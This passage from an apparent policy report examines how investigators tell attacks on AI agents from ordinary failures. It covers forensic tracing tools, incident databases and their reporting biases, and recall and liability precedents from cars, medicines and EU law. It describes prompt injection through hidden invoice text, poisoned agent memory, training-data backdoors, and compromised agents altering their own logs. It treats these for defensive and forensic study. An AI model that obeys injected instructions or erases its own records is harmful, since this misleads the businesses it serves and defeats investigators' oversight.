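Ordinary errors need different methods. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that techniques for tracing poisoned data did poorly on failures in which small errors build up over several steps, because there may be no single bad input. In *AgentHallu* (2026), 13 language models had considerable difficulty finding the steps at which ordinary errors began in 693 agent runs. An investigator who can't find an ordinary cause may be tempted to conclude there was an attack. A better test for legal purposes would mix attacks with ordinary malfunctions and require a tool to tell them apart. The main tests of TracLLM, AttnTrace, AgentTracer and Origin did not do this.

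| Experiment | Was the input abnormal? | Did someone design it to cause harm? | Who designed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise measurements | Perhaps, if the original picture is available | A very small alteration is a hint | No evidence |
| TracLLM | Finds influential text, normal or not | Only if the text makes it plain | No evidence |
| AttnTrace | Yes, with a detector and some false alarms | Only if the text makes it plain | No evidence beyond where the text was |
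| AgentTracer | Finds actions outside the user's request | Good evidence if the chain leads to an instruction | Finds the page or email, not its author |
| Origin | Finds where suspect content entered | Only if someone examines the content | May lead to a file, not its author |

### Poisoned memory and training data

Investigators can search an agent's stored memory much as they would search a document. The TracLLM researchers used five different methods to plant three malicious records in the memory of a healthcare agent, and TracLLM found at least 98% of them. Removing the records it returned cut the attacks' success rate from between 74% and 93% to 7% or less.

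Training data is harder to examine because it usually stays with the developer. TracLLM and AttnTrace trace outputs only to text the model reads while working, and their creators leave training data to future research. A developer can compare the model with an earlier version, check it for backdoors and estimate which training examples influenced an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that such techniques give indications rather than automatic proof, and that results for large models are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

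The researchers illustrate the problem with an invented case in which an AI financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces this with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm that uses the assistant has only logs and stored documents, so it reaches its conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator sees only the outputs and cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or its inputs. These confidence levels are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, but the unequal access to evidence is realistic. It also complicates compensation, because the party with the best evidence may be the defendant.

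Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want investigators to consider that a system may have worked as built and still done harm. This is sensible, because an investigator who starts with a list of attacks will probably find something that resembles one of them.

### Running the agent again

Engineers can often retest a brake that failed, but an agent may behave differently the second time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The documents it searches may also have changed, or the developer may have updated the model without telling anyone, so that the version that failed no longer exists. TracLLM avoided the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely word, and AttnTrace did the same or came very close to it, but agents in everyday use may not run that way.

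Suppose hidden text in the workshop's invoice makes the agent pay the wrong account in one run out of five. An investigator who runs the agent ten times, with a simulated bank, has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing no failure. A better test is to run it 100 times with the text and 100 times without. If it fails about 20 times with the text and never without it, the text almost certainly contributes to the failure. If it fails 20 times with the text and 15 times without, the difference could easily be chance. This test can't establish what the writer of the text intended, and investigators can't run it on a web page that nobody saved.

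Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, distinguish reproducing an incident from producing evidence that will stand up in court. They recommend keeping a tamper-proof record of everything the agent read, because manipulated text may exist only while the agent is running. A compromised agent may alter its own logs, and an attacker who knows what a company records can design an attack that leaves no trace in those records. The paper describes attacks on forensic methods as "largely unexplored" for AI agents. So finding no tampering in the workshop's logs is only weak evidence that nobody attacked the agent. NIST's November bulletin on incident management listed evidence collection as an area for future work.

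## What incident databases and surveys record

People who enter an incident in a public database usually have only a few news articles, so they know far less about it than an investigator with the agent and its logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public data leave out an agent's chain of thought and browser history. The workshop would need the browser history to find out whether a web page had misled its purchasing agent. Published figures on how many AI incidents are attacks therefore involve a good deal of guesswork, and they depend even more on what the collector decided to count.

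### Collections built from the news

The largest collection is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Both definitions apply regardless of the cause.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. Language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then from the individual articles. Another model writes the description and labels from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify the facts. It reports about 10 new entries a day in one place and about 30 in another.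 The higher figure looks right for late 2026, since the displayed total was 18,935 around 10 November and rose by 598 over the next three weeks, or about 28 a day. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and then began relabelling older entries, so a rise between 2023 and 2026 may partly reflect the change.

The models accept a wide range of entries. Those for 1 December 2026 include a forecast of collapsing asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit, both classed as hazards. A breach of Canadian government networks seems to appear twice, once alone and once combined with a test on a simulated network in Britain. The OECD's *Global Surge in Cyber Attacks Linked to GenAI Data Exposure and Ransomware* (2026) covers a worldwide rise in ransomware in a single entry.

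The monitor's labels are a bigger obstacle to counting adversarial failures than its loose entries. They cover the principle at stake, the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task, but they do not separate attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. Among 17 of the entries for 1 December, five concern cyberattacks or the risk of them, and in all five AI helps the attacker. None plainly describes someone tricking an AI system. Searching the monitor for cyberattacks would therefore give a badly wrong count of attacks on AI.

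The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, is smaller and has human editors. Anyone can submit a report. It had more than 1,200 incidents and near misses by October 2025, five years after its launch, according to Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. MIT publishes a tracker that uses a language model to classify these incidents, and about half are tagged "intentional". That share does not measure how many incidents are attacks on AI systems. The largest group in the tracker involves malicious actors, and the vast majority of that group consists of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. A fraudster who clones a voice to get money from someone is attacking that person, not the AI system, which does what the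 fraudster wants without having to be tricked.

The tracker's classifications also call for some caution. MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but TIME noted that the approach had not yet been fully validated.

### CSET's six mechanisms

Hoffmann's study comes closer to isolating attacks, because it sorts incidents by how the harm came about. Three of its six mechanisms are intentional:

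- *Harm by design*: the developer built the system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures.
- *AI misuse*: a user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends against the developer's wishes.
- *Attacks on AI systems*: a cyberattack makes the system do something harmful, or stops it from doing what it should.

The other three are unintentional:

- *AI failures*: errors, malfunctions and bias.
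- *Failures of human oversight*: the person supervising the system does not catch its mistake.
- *Integration harm*: a system that works as intended does damage because of where somebody has deployed it.

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Because those incidents were not a random sample, Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 more. AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, playing a part in 89 of the 200, though one incident can involve several mechanisms. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one. The share of incidents involving AI failures has a sampling error of about seven percentage points in either direction.

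Hoffmann concludes that most incidents are unintentional, while the MIT tracker classifies about half as intentional. Both use the same database, but they cover different sets of incidents, and many deepfake incidents have since been added. Their coding rules also differ. When it was unclear whether a developer had meant to do harm, Hoffmann assumed not. This is a reasonable default, but a coder with the opposite default could have reported a larger intentional share from the same articles.

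Most of the incidents that Hoffmann classes as attacks took place in experiments and hurt nobody. Researchers showed that they could change the answers of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, steer a Tesla towards oncoming traffic and get ChatGPT to reveal training data. The attacks that did real harm were often jailbreaks. All the attacks targeted systems already in use, so none involved poisoning training data. Either such poisoning has been rare or nobody has traced a harmful failure back to it, and news reports are not enough to determine which.

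Hoffmann classifies some adversarial failures as misuse, which makes sense for a study of who meant to do harm, but a count of "attacks on AI systems" then leaves them out. For example, antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller" so that Google's image search would show them to anyone who typed those words. On TikTok, trolls flagged videos by minority creators in large numbers, because enough flags could lead the moderation software to remove a video that broke no rule. Both are adversarial failures because people designed an input to make an AI system act wrongly.

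### Agent incidents and security tags

A September 2026 paper by Pustozerova and colleagues charts AI incidents over time. One line shows the OECD monitor's total. The others show incidents that involve agents, incidents with a CVE (an official identifier for a known software flaw) and incidents with an AI security tag. Pustozerova and colleagues call the security-related part "a significant fraction", but the chart doesn't give a reliable percentage, because only the total comes from the OECD and the other lines rely on a dataset with quite different rules.

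That dataset is Guilherme Jr's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026). At its release it had 7,725 entries, described as real-world and research incidents. An entry can be an actual break-in, a published flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, a researcher's demonstration or a finding from a company's own tests. There is also one entry for each probe in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. The total is a fair measure of how much security researchers publish about AI. The dataset excludes harms from bias unless they involve a security problem, so it can't be used to compare attacks with failures in general. When the dataset's software merges duplicate entries, it keeps the highest severity rating. Users can filter the entries by category and by how thoroughly they were vetted.

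The company Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* avoids much of this confusion. It sorts each record into one of four classes: an attack or misuse observed "in the wild", a safety failure not triggered by an adversary, a disclosed vulnerability, or a research demonstration. It records separately whether anyone was harmed, and never counts a demonstration as harm. This is close to a cause-neutral record with an added question about an attacker. But the registry has no class for cases where the cause is unknown. If the workshop's agent paid the wrong account and nobody found any tampering, a curator would have to classify the case as an attack or a safety failure, or leave it out.

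Other collectors define these terms differently. Arslan's article on a market-research site, *AI Agent Vulnerability with 192 Real-life Incidents*, lists more safety failures than security exploits between March 2016 and May 2026. But Arslan defines a safety failure as harm that the agent's controls should have blocked, which could include a jailbreak, so these figures can't meaningfully be added to Enkrypt AI's.

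| Collection | Size | How entries get in | What it offers on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | About 19,533 by December 2026 | Language models select news events | Labels mix attacks on AI with attacks that use AI |
| AI Incident Database, as classified by MIT | Over 1,200 by October 2025 | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | About half intentional, many of them scams |
| Hoffmann's random sample | 200 | Drawn from the AI Incident Database | 89 AI failures; attacks far less common |
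| Guilherme Jr | 7,725 at release in 2026 | Merged from vulnerability lists, databases, blogs and papers | Nearly all security-related, by selection |

### What practitioners report

Surveys could in principle capture incidents that never make the news. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared nine databases as they stood in June 2024 and found only one devoted solely to AI security. It contained 32 incidents, which Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had compiled using anonymous reports. Bieringer and colleagues inferred that AI security incidents did not yet seem widespread. That may well have been true in 2024, but the database did not count the companies that had nothing to report, so it cannot show what share of companies had been attacked.

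Newer surveys do not fill this gap because they cover other topics. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models and surveyed 86 practitioners. They asked how important various failures seemed, how often people took steps to prevent them and what made prevention difficult. The developers were generally well aware of the risks but often did too little about them when choosing a model. The researchers counted both accidents and the work of malicious actors as failures, so the survey could not have isolated attacks.

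OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) covers a 2026 survey by the security company Bitdefender, in which 59.2% of respondents said they had experienced AI-driven social engineering in the previous 12 months. Social engineering means deceiving people, for example with a convincing fake email, so respondents could have experienced it even if their own AI systems had not failed or they had no AI systems.

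OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, has compared practitioners' opinions with incident records. It bases its list of the ten greatest risks in language model applications, updated in August 2026, on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For this edition, according to ReversingLabs, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records, 6,639 of them detailed enough for software to sort. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have been in the top ten by the number of recorded incidents alone.

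According to OWASP, few successful prompt injections reach a public database because companies work so hard to prevent them. Two other explanations are also plausible. Practitioners may overrate a danger they hear about constantly. Also, when an injection leaks customers' data, the record may describe only the leak, and a classifier would then probably put it under disclosure of sensitive information. The OWASP figures do not show which explanation matters most.

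### Whether attackers still prefer cheaper methods

Pustozerova and colleagues also write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers to sophisticated attacks optimised against a particular AI model. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024, when companies had given far fewer AI agents access to email and money than they have now.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the view that attackers prefer conventional break-ins to adversarial examples. According to SC Media's summary, OWASP's review of first-quarter incidents found that attackers targeted identity systems, excessive permissions and supply chains, not only the models. On 1 December the OECD monitor recorded a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about hackers who use AI agents to speed up attacks on government networks. Such tools make conventional break-ins easier still,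 which gives criminals even less reason to compute an adversarial example.

But prompt injection also takes little effort. A fraudster who puts a line of white text in an invoice needs no access to the model and no mathematics, and the same line may work on every workshop that uses the same agent. Adversa AI, a security vendor, attributed 35% of the real-world AI security incidents in its 2025 report to simple prompts. A vendor's selection of cases is poor evidence of how common such attacks are, but it does show that criminals need not be sophisticated. The older finding still holds for attacks that require heavy computation, but it is a weak reason to expect few adversarial failures of agents. If attackers choose the easiest method, the number of prompt injections will depend on how much an agent can do for anyone who gets an instruction to it.

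### How the biases distort the share of attacks

Most of these collections draw on published reports, so they miss incidents that nobody found interesting enough to report. Hoffmann warns that attention-grabbing cases are overrepresented. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges this bias in its own intake, which includes many deepfake scams because the press covers them heavily. If a robot misreads a sign and stops just short of a pedestrian, the press may be more likely to report it when the sign had strange stickers on it than when it was merely rusty.

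Companies' silence can have the opposite effect by leaving attacks unreported. A business that has paid a fraudster may prefer not to tell its customers, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that fear of exposing trade secrets discourages reporting. An ordinary chatbot error, by contrast, often happens in front of a customer who can post a screenshot.

These effects can be large. Suppose 1,000 failures occur in a year, of which 100, or 10%, are attacks. If the press reports one attack in ten but only one accident in a hundred, a database will contain 10 attacks and 9 accidents, and attacks will appear to cause more than half of all failures. If companies instead conceal 99 attacks in 100 while one accident in ten becomes public, the database will contain 1 attack and 90 accidents, and attacks will appear to cause about 1%. Nobody can correct for these effects because the real reporting rates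 are unknown.

Coders then have to guess at intent, usually from an article whose writer didn't know it either. Experiments on attribution have shown that intent is hard to determine even with complete logs. AI agents add cases that hardly fit the categories, such as the 2026 Hugging Face breach, in which the intruder was an AI agent.

### Failures per use

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how dangerous a system is, because it would not show how often people used it. Suppose one purchasing agent makes 20 wrong payments in a year while processing 200 million invoices, and another makes 5 while processing one million. The second agent makes fewer wrong payments in total but 50 times as many per invoice.

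The OECD notes that the incidents it counts have fallen as a share of AI events in the news. That share will fall if companies announce more products, even if just as many people get hurt. Enkrypt AI states that its registry gives no base rates and that its counts track "who publishes, not who gets attacked".

Developers could supply the number of uses from their own records, but for adversarial failures the number of attempts also matters. If five malicious invoices arrived and all five worked, the agent has no useful defence. If 50,000 arrived and five worked, it is blocking 9,999 in every 10,000. The workshop's insurer could set a premium from the failures per invoice, as long as attackers behaved next year as they did last year. An engineer judging whether the agent would withstand more attacks needs the failures per attempt. That number is much harder to get, because nobody has a reason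 to report a malicious invoice that achieves nothing.

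## When regulators have treated a deliberate attack as a product defect

Regulators sometimes have to decide what to do about a flaw long before anyone can measure its failure rate per use or per attempt. In July 2015 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Fiat Chrysler to recall about 1.4 million vehicles because two researchers had taken control of a Jeep remotely, although it knew of no crash or injury from such an attack. In June 2023 NHTSA declined to order a recall of Hyundai and Kia cars that teenagers were stealing with a screwdriver and a USB cable, and often crashing. It said the thefts were criminal conduct and a matter for the police.

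### The legal test for a recall

The same statute governed both decisions. It lets NHTSA require a recall if a vehicle breaches a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. Safety here means protecting the public from an unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. A car can meet every standard and still be defective. In either case, the manufacturer must notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge.

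These definitions don't mention attackers. The closest guidance from the courts concerns careless owners. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke when people overloaded them, a federal appeals court held that failures caused by an owner's abuse count if the abuse is foreseeable. It also required a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number. That requirement suits worn or overloaded parts better than security flaws, which may cause no failures until somebody exploits them.

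### The Jeep recall

The researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, hacked into the Jeep through its entertainment system. Krisher (2016) reported for the Associated Press that they could change the car's speed and control its brakes, transmission and windscreen wipers.

Fiat Chrysler's American arm already knew about the weakness. In a chronology for NHTSA, FCA US (2015) wrote that an outside tester had found it in January 2014. A communications port had been left open unintentionally, and the radio accepted commands through it without checking who sent them. The company began putting a fix into new cars in July 2014, but didn't release the update to owners of older cars until 16 July 2015, when it described the update as a "product improvement".

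Five days later a magazine described the hack, and on the same day NHTSA's defects office asked the company to turn the update into a safety recall. The company said it knew of no hacking outside research. By 23 July the mobile network had also closed the port remotely, which left only a short-range risk. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) put the range at about 30 metres and the share of owners affected at about 3%. An internal committee concluded that the vulnerability was not legally a defect, but agreed to a recall out of caution. According to Automotive Fleet's *FCA US Recall to Address Hacking Risk* (2015), the company also said that manipulating a vehicle remotely without authorisation is a crime.

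The recall was therefore based on a demonstration. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the notice that opened the agency's check of the recall, lists no complaints, crashes or injuries. The agency's closing summary, which *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004* reproduces, covers 30 complaints or field reports of thefts from cars or odd behaviour that might have been hacking. The agency could not confirm hacking in any of them, and 26 had arrived after the magazine article. A count of suspected car hackings that summer would have shown a sudden rise, even though no attack had been established.

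The case is a weaker precedent than it looks. The manufacturer gave in within two days and never conceded the legal point, so no court considered whether a car is defective because a stranger can hack it. *Important Safety Recall*, FCA US's letter to owners, says the company "has decided that a defect" exists. The company had told NHTSA the opposite, and the letter probably differs because federal rules prescribe that sentence for recall letters.

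### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Hyundai and Kia, two affiliated companies, sold millions of cars in the United States without an engine immobilizer, an electronic device that prevents the engine from starting without the right key. In *Moshi et al. v. Kia Motors Am., Inc., et al* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed two design-defect claims over crashes to proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that by 2015, 96% of other manufacturers' cars had an immobilizer, compared with 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's. They also alleged that an immobilizer costs about $170, that the ignition assembly broke apart with minimal force, and that people with little technical skill could steal the cars in under 90 seconds.

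Videos then made the method widely known. *NHTSA's (Not/Can't Be) On It* (Kane, Liberman and Black, 2024) cites insurance data in which theft reports for these cars rose from 1 per 1,000 in the first half of 2020 to 11.2 per 1,000 in the first half of 2023, while the rate for other makes stayed flat. Many of the thieves could barely drive, and *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (Minnesota Attorney General, 2025) ties the 2022 thefts in Minneapolis alone to 265 motor vehicle accidents and five homicides.

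In April 2023 the attorneys general of 18 states asked NHTSA for a recall of Kia and Hyundai cars over a wave of thefts. Cem Hatipoglu, an enforcement official, replied that the agency had not determined that the issue was either a safety defect or a breach of a standard, which stops short of finding the cars sound (KARE 11, *Feds decline Kia, Hyundai recall despite wave of deadly thefts*, 2023). His main reason was that the federal standard does not require immobilizers. Another was that the recall criteria do not account for criminals who break open the steering column and remove the ignition lock (Asia Business Daily, *'Does Not Meet Recall Criteria' Conclusion*). The agency had already told reporters that the thefts involved criminal conduct and fell under the jurisdiction of law enforcement (Fortune, 2023).

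That last reason is hard to reconcile with the agency's own rules. eCFR's *Standard No. 114; Theft protection and rollaway prevention* gives the standard's purpose as reducing crashes that result from theft and from vehicles rolling away. When the government adopted the standard in 1968, it cited evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars became involved in accidents, and it wanted to protect the "innocent members of the public" whom those cars killed and injured. A standard against theft would have no purpose if criminal conduct put a problem outside the agency's responsibility.

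The wording of the standard gave the agency a better excuse. Once the driver removes the key, the starting system must prevent "normal activation" of the engine, and it is unclear whether breaking open the column and turning the switch with a USB plug counts as normal. Safety Research & Strategies (2023), a firm that petitioned for a clearer rule, reported that an agency spokesperson had blamed the lack of a definition for the agency's failure to act more forcefully. Kane and colleagues, who write for the same firm, add that in the agency's compliance test a technician takes out the key and tries to start the car without it. The procedure does not call for breaking anything, which is roughly like testing the workshop's purchasing agent only on honest invoices, although it lets the agency authorise other methods.

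There is also a reasonable argument for the refusal, though it is stronger against the charge that the cars breached a standard than against the charge that they were defective. A thief can steal any car with enough effort, and the standard deliberately left the choice of technology to manufacturers. Recalling millions of cars for lacking a device that no rule required would come close to writing a new rule and applying it to the past. But most defects that lead to recalls breach no standard, and the states also made the narrower complaint that thieves could easily break the ignition lock apart.

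### Why the agency treated them differently

The involvement of a crime does not explain why the decisions differed, because hacking a stranger's Jeep on the motorway would also have been a crime. Nor does the record of harm, which would have supported the opposite decisions. In a draft enforcement bulletin of April 2016, NHTSA proposed to judge security vulnerabilities by, among other things, how much expertise and equipment an attacker needs and how widely the method is known. On those criteria the Hyundai and Kia flaw was much worse, since thieves needed only a cable and a video, while the Jeep hack had taken two specialists a long time and, according to the company, physical access to a vehicle.

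A more convincing difference is whether the vehicle obeys its driver. A hacked Jeep does not, so the danger comes from the vehicle's own performance, which is the statute's language. A stolen Kia does what the person at the wheel wants, and the danger comes from that person's driving. The delivery robot is like the Jeep, because it misreads the stickers and drives into the pedestrian by itself. Prompt injection is harder to classify. The purchasing agent that follows hidden text in an invoice has malfunctioned from the workshop's point of view, but, like a car that starts for anyone who gets in, it has also done what a thief told it to do.

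Cost may also have mattered, though NHTSA did not give it as a reason. Fiat Chrysler had already written its update when the agency asked for a recall. Hyundai and Kia later estimated that their hardware fix could cost more than $500 million.

### What the states obtained

State attorneys general obtained much of what NHTSA had not ordered, but only in December 2025. Hyundai and Kia settled with 35 of them, by Minnesota's count, and agreed to offer a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition cylinder, to fit immobilizers in all future cars sold in the United States, and to pay up to $4.5 million to owners whose cars thieves had damaged. They also agreed to pay the states another $4.5 million for the cost of their investigation. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025), issued while the agreement still needed a court's approval,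 counts 36 attorneys general and describes the settlement as resolving allegations that the companies had violated federal safety standards. NHTSA had not found such a violation, and the settlement does not establish whether there was one.

Nearly all the money goes into prevention. Owners can claim restitution under the settlement only if they had received the earlier software update, or had an appointment for it, and suffered a theft or attempted theft on or after 29 April 2025. A separate class action also provides some payments. Cities and insurers have had to sue to recover their own losses. *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) reports that Newark sued over more than $1 million in police overtime and about 200 insurers are pursuing over $1 billion, in claims that an appeals court revived in September 2026.

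### Recall or service campaign

In 2023 Hyundai and Kia offered free software updates for about 8.3 million of the cars, as a voluntary service campaign. An owner who accepted the update might have noticed little difference from a recall, but the campaign differed in what the companies had to do and what the public could find out.

| | Fiat Chrysler, 2015 | Hyundai and Kia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harm at the time | None | Thousands of thefts, some followed by fatal crashes |
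| Legal form of the fix | Safety recall | Voluntary service campaign |
| First fix | Software update, and a port closed by the mobile network | Software update for most cars |
| Who paid for the fix | The manufacturer | The manufacturers |
| Check on whether it worked | NHTSA opened an inquiry the next day | Meetings and regular updates to NHTSA |
| Public figures on progress | Quarterly reports | None required |

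The quarterly reports show the Jeep recall's progress in detail. According to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), the company had fixed 1,134,759 vehicles by July 2016 and 1,397,612 a year later, which left about 19,000 of the 1.4 million. For the thefts, Hyundai told reporters that it sent NHTSA completion figures every week, but Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained to Fortune that the public could not track how well the campaign was working. NOLN's *Nearly 5M Kias and Hyundais Remain Vulnerable to Theft* put the number of unrepaired cars at 4.9 million, using figures from the vehicle-history company CARFAX.

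Recall status does not explain the whole difference. Fiat Chrysler mailed owners a USB drive with the update, and at least some of them later received letters stating that the company had already repaired their cars. Hyundai and Kia owners had to visit a dealer. A formal recall would have required Hyundai and Kia to report regularly on how many cars they had repaired, but not to show that the repair worked. NHTSA checked the Jeep remedy in a separate inquiry. The main weakness of the Hyundai and Kia campaign was the remedy. Kane and colleagues collected cases in Omaha, Louisville and Milwaukee in which thieves took cars that already had the update. A Kia manager explained that the update worked only if the owner locked the car with the remote control. In December 2023 the companies began offering the metal sleeve, but only for cars that could not take the software. Other owners had to wait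 for the settlement.

The Jeep documents also show that a regulator can publish a lot about a security flaw without revealing how to carry out the attack. They describe the open port and the firewall that let outside devices connect, but they contain no working code, and the network operator had closed the port before NHTSA posted them. No one could have kept the theft method secret, because the instructions were on YouTube.

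### The Tylenol rule

Medicine regulators faced the same problem three decades earlier. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that someone had filled with cyanide. The poisoner had apparently bought or taken bottles from shops and put them back after tampering with them. The manufacturer had done nothing wrong by the standards of the time. No one has been convicted of the killings, and the attacker remains unknown.

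In early November, less than six weeks after the first deaths and without waiting for the police, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule that most medicines sold without a prescription must have packaging that shows visibly if someone has opened it. Although an attack prompted the rule, a medicine without such packaging counts as adulterated or misbranded whether or not anyone has touched it, so an inspector has to look only at the packaging. Manufacturers paid for the new seals and presumably passed the cost on to buyers. Congress dealt with the criminal side separately in 1983, when it made tampering with consumer products a federal crime.

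In 1986 cyanide in capsules killed people in New York and Washington State, even though the packages had the required seals. The FDA tightened its rule, which now requires hard gelatin capsules to be sealed individually as well as packed in a tamper-evident container. Regulators of AI systems should likewise expect a standard to stop the easy version of an attack and to need changing when somebody finds another way to attack.

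### When the FBI takes over

A deliberate attack can also change who leads the investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent future ones and publishes its findings. A 2000 statute requires it to give the FBI priority if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, notifies the board that circumstances reasonably indicate that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The board may still continue its own work.

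This attacker condition has a very low threshold, because it requires only reasonable grounds to think that there may have been an attack, not proof. The explosion of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island in 1996, which came before the statute, shows that such grounds can turn out to be wrong. The FBI suspected a bomb or a missile, investigated for 16 months and found no evidence of a crime. In 2000 the safety board concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. If a driverless bus crashed beside a sign with odd stickers on it, it would be at least as reasonable to suspect an attack.

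Which agency leads an investigation matters because prosecutors need to keep evidence intact and often secret until a trial, whereas safety engineers want to warn other operators at once. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, the National Transportation Safety Board gave the FBI technical help but issued no accident reports of its own on the four flights. Even so, the Federal Aviation Administration soon required stronger cockpit doors. It could act quickly because the method of attack was already public. If an AI model is poisoned, however, criminal investigators may keep the method secret.

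### Three EU laws on products and AI

American officials had to fit attacks into a definition of "defect" that does not mention them, whereas recent EU laws refer to attacks explicitly, though in different ways.

The AI Act of 2024 separates errors from attacks. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, policing and safety-critical products. Article 15(4) requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Article 15(5) requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples, and its wording on inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake probably covers prompt injection. Jailbreaks fit less well because the attacker is usually an authorised user.

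If the delivery robot counted as high-risk, rust on the sign would fall under Article 15(4) and stickers under Article 15(5). The distinction makes little difference in most respects, because the manufacturer must meet both requirements before it sells the robot, the maximum fines are the same, and a system that fails either requirement must be corrected, disabled, withdrawn or recalled. An authority that didn't know where the marks came from could test the robot against both paragraphs.

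The division between errors and attacks matters more for proof. The law requires the robot to be as resilient as possible to errors, but its security measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A manufacturer can obtain a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme, and the authority must then presume that the robot meets the cybersecurity requirement as far as the certificate covers it. No such certificate exists for resilience to errors. After an accident, a certified manufacturer might therefore prefer the cause to be stickers, which count as an attack, rather than rust, which counts as an error.

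The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, makes attacks part of the ordinary assessment of whether a consumer product is safe. Where the nature of the product requires it, the assessment must cover the cybersecurity features needed to protect the product from outside influences, "including malicious third parties", if these could affect safety. A toy that a stranger can hack and make overheat can thus be unsafe in the same sense as one with a faulty battery. The remedy is also the same: in a recall, the company must normally offer the consumer a free choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The recall notice may not play down the risk by using words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by pointing out that nobody has reported an accident. Fiat Chrysler's recall report would have needed rewriting to meet this standard, because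 it described a "Voluntary Safety Recall" meant to put customers' minds at rest.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, probably covers the delivery robot most directly. Control systems must withstand intended and unintended external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This covers both rust and stickers, so the manufacturer has to design for both. Manufacturers could still argue that an attack was not foreseeable, but that gets harder each year because so many researchers have published attacks on road signs. A separate requirement covers accidental and intentional corruption of software and data, and requires the machine to collect evidence of interventions in its safety-critical software. This log would help to detect someone who had altered the robot's program, but would not record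 who had put stickers on a sign.

None of this helps the furniture workshop much. Both product regulations protect people's health and safety, and the machinery one also covers property and the environment in some circumstances, but a payment to the wrong account injures nobody. A purchasing agent that pays invoices is also unlikely to be a high-risk system under the AI Act. The workshop depends on its contract and on whatever rules govern its bank and its insurer.

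### Software that changes every week

A recall works well for a car because the manufacturer can list the affected vehicles by number, fix each one and count those that remain. Software on a developer's own servers is easier to fix in one respect, because a single update reaches every customer at once. The work that took Fiat Chrysler two years would take an afternoon. Recall law already allows for remote fixes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because drivers could misuse its Autopilot system, and it sent the remedy over the air. A recall is a legal status that carries duties to notify and report, and it does not require cars to return to a garage.

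It is much harder to tell whether a fix for prompt injection has worked. Closing the Jeep's port permanently removed that route, but blocking one injected prompt leaves other wordings, and the blocked one may work again on next month's model. The update for the Hyundai and Kia cars is a closer comparison, because it blocked the method in the videos and thieves still got past it. The metal sleeve protects the part thieves have to reach. Its nearest equivalent in the payment case is a limit on what the purchasing agent can do without confirmation.

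Evidence also disappears faster with AI systems. Investigators can still buy and test a 2014 Jeep Cherokee with its original radio, but they cannot buy a model version that the developer has replaced. A developer that quietly patches the flaw may protect its customers but unintentionally destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Software also has no good equivalent of the Tylenol seal, which lets shoppers see tampering. The workshop's owner cannot see an attack written in white text on a white page.

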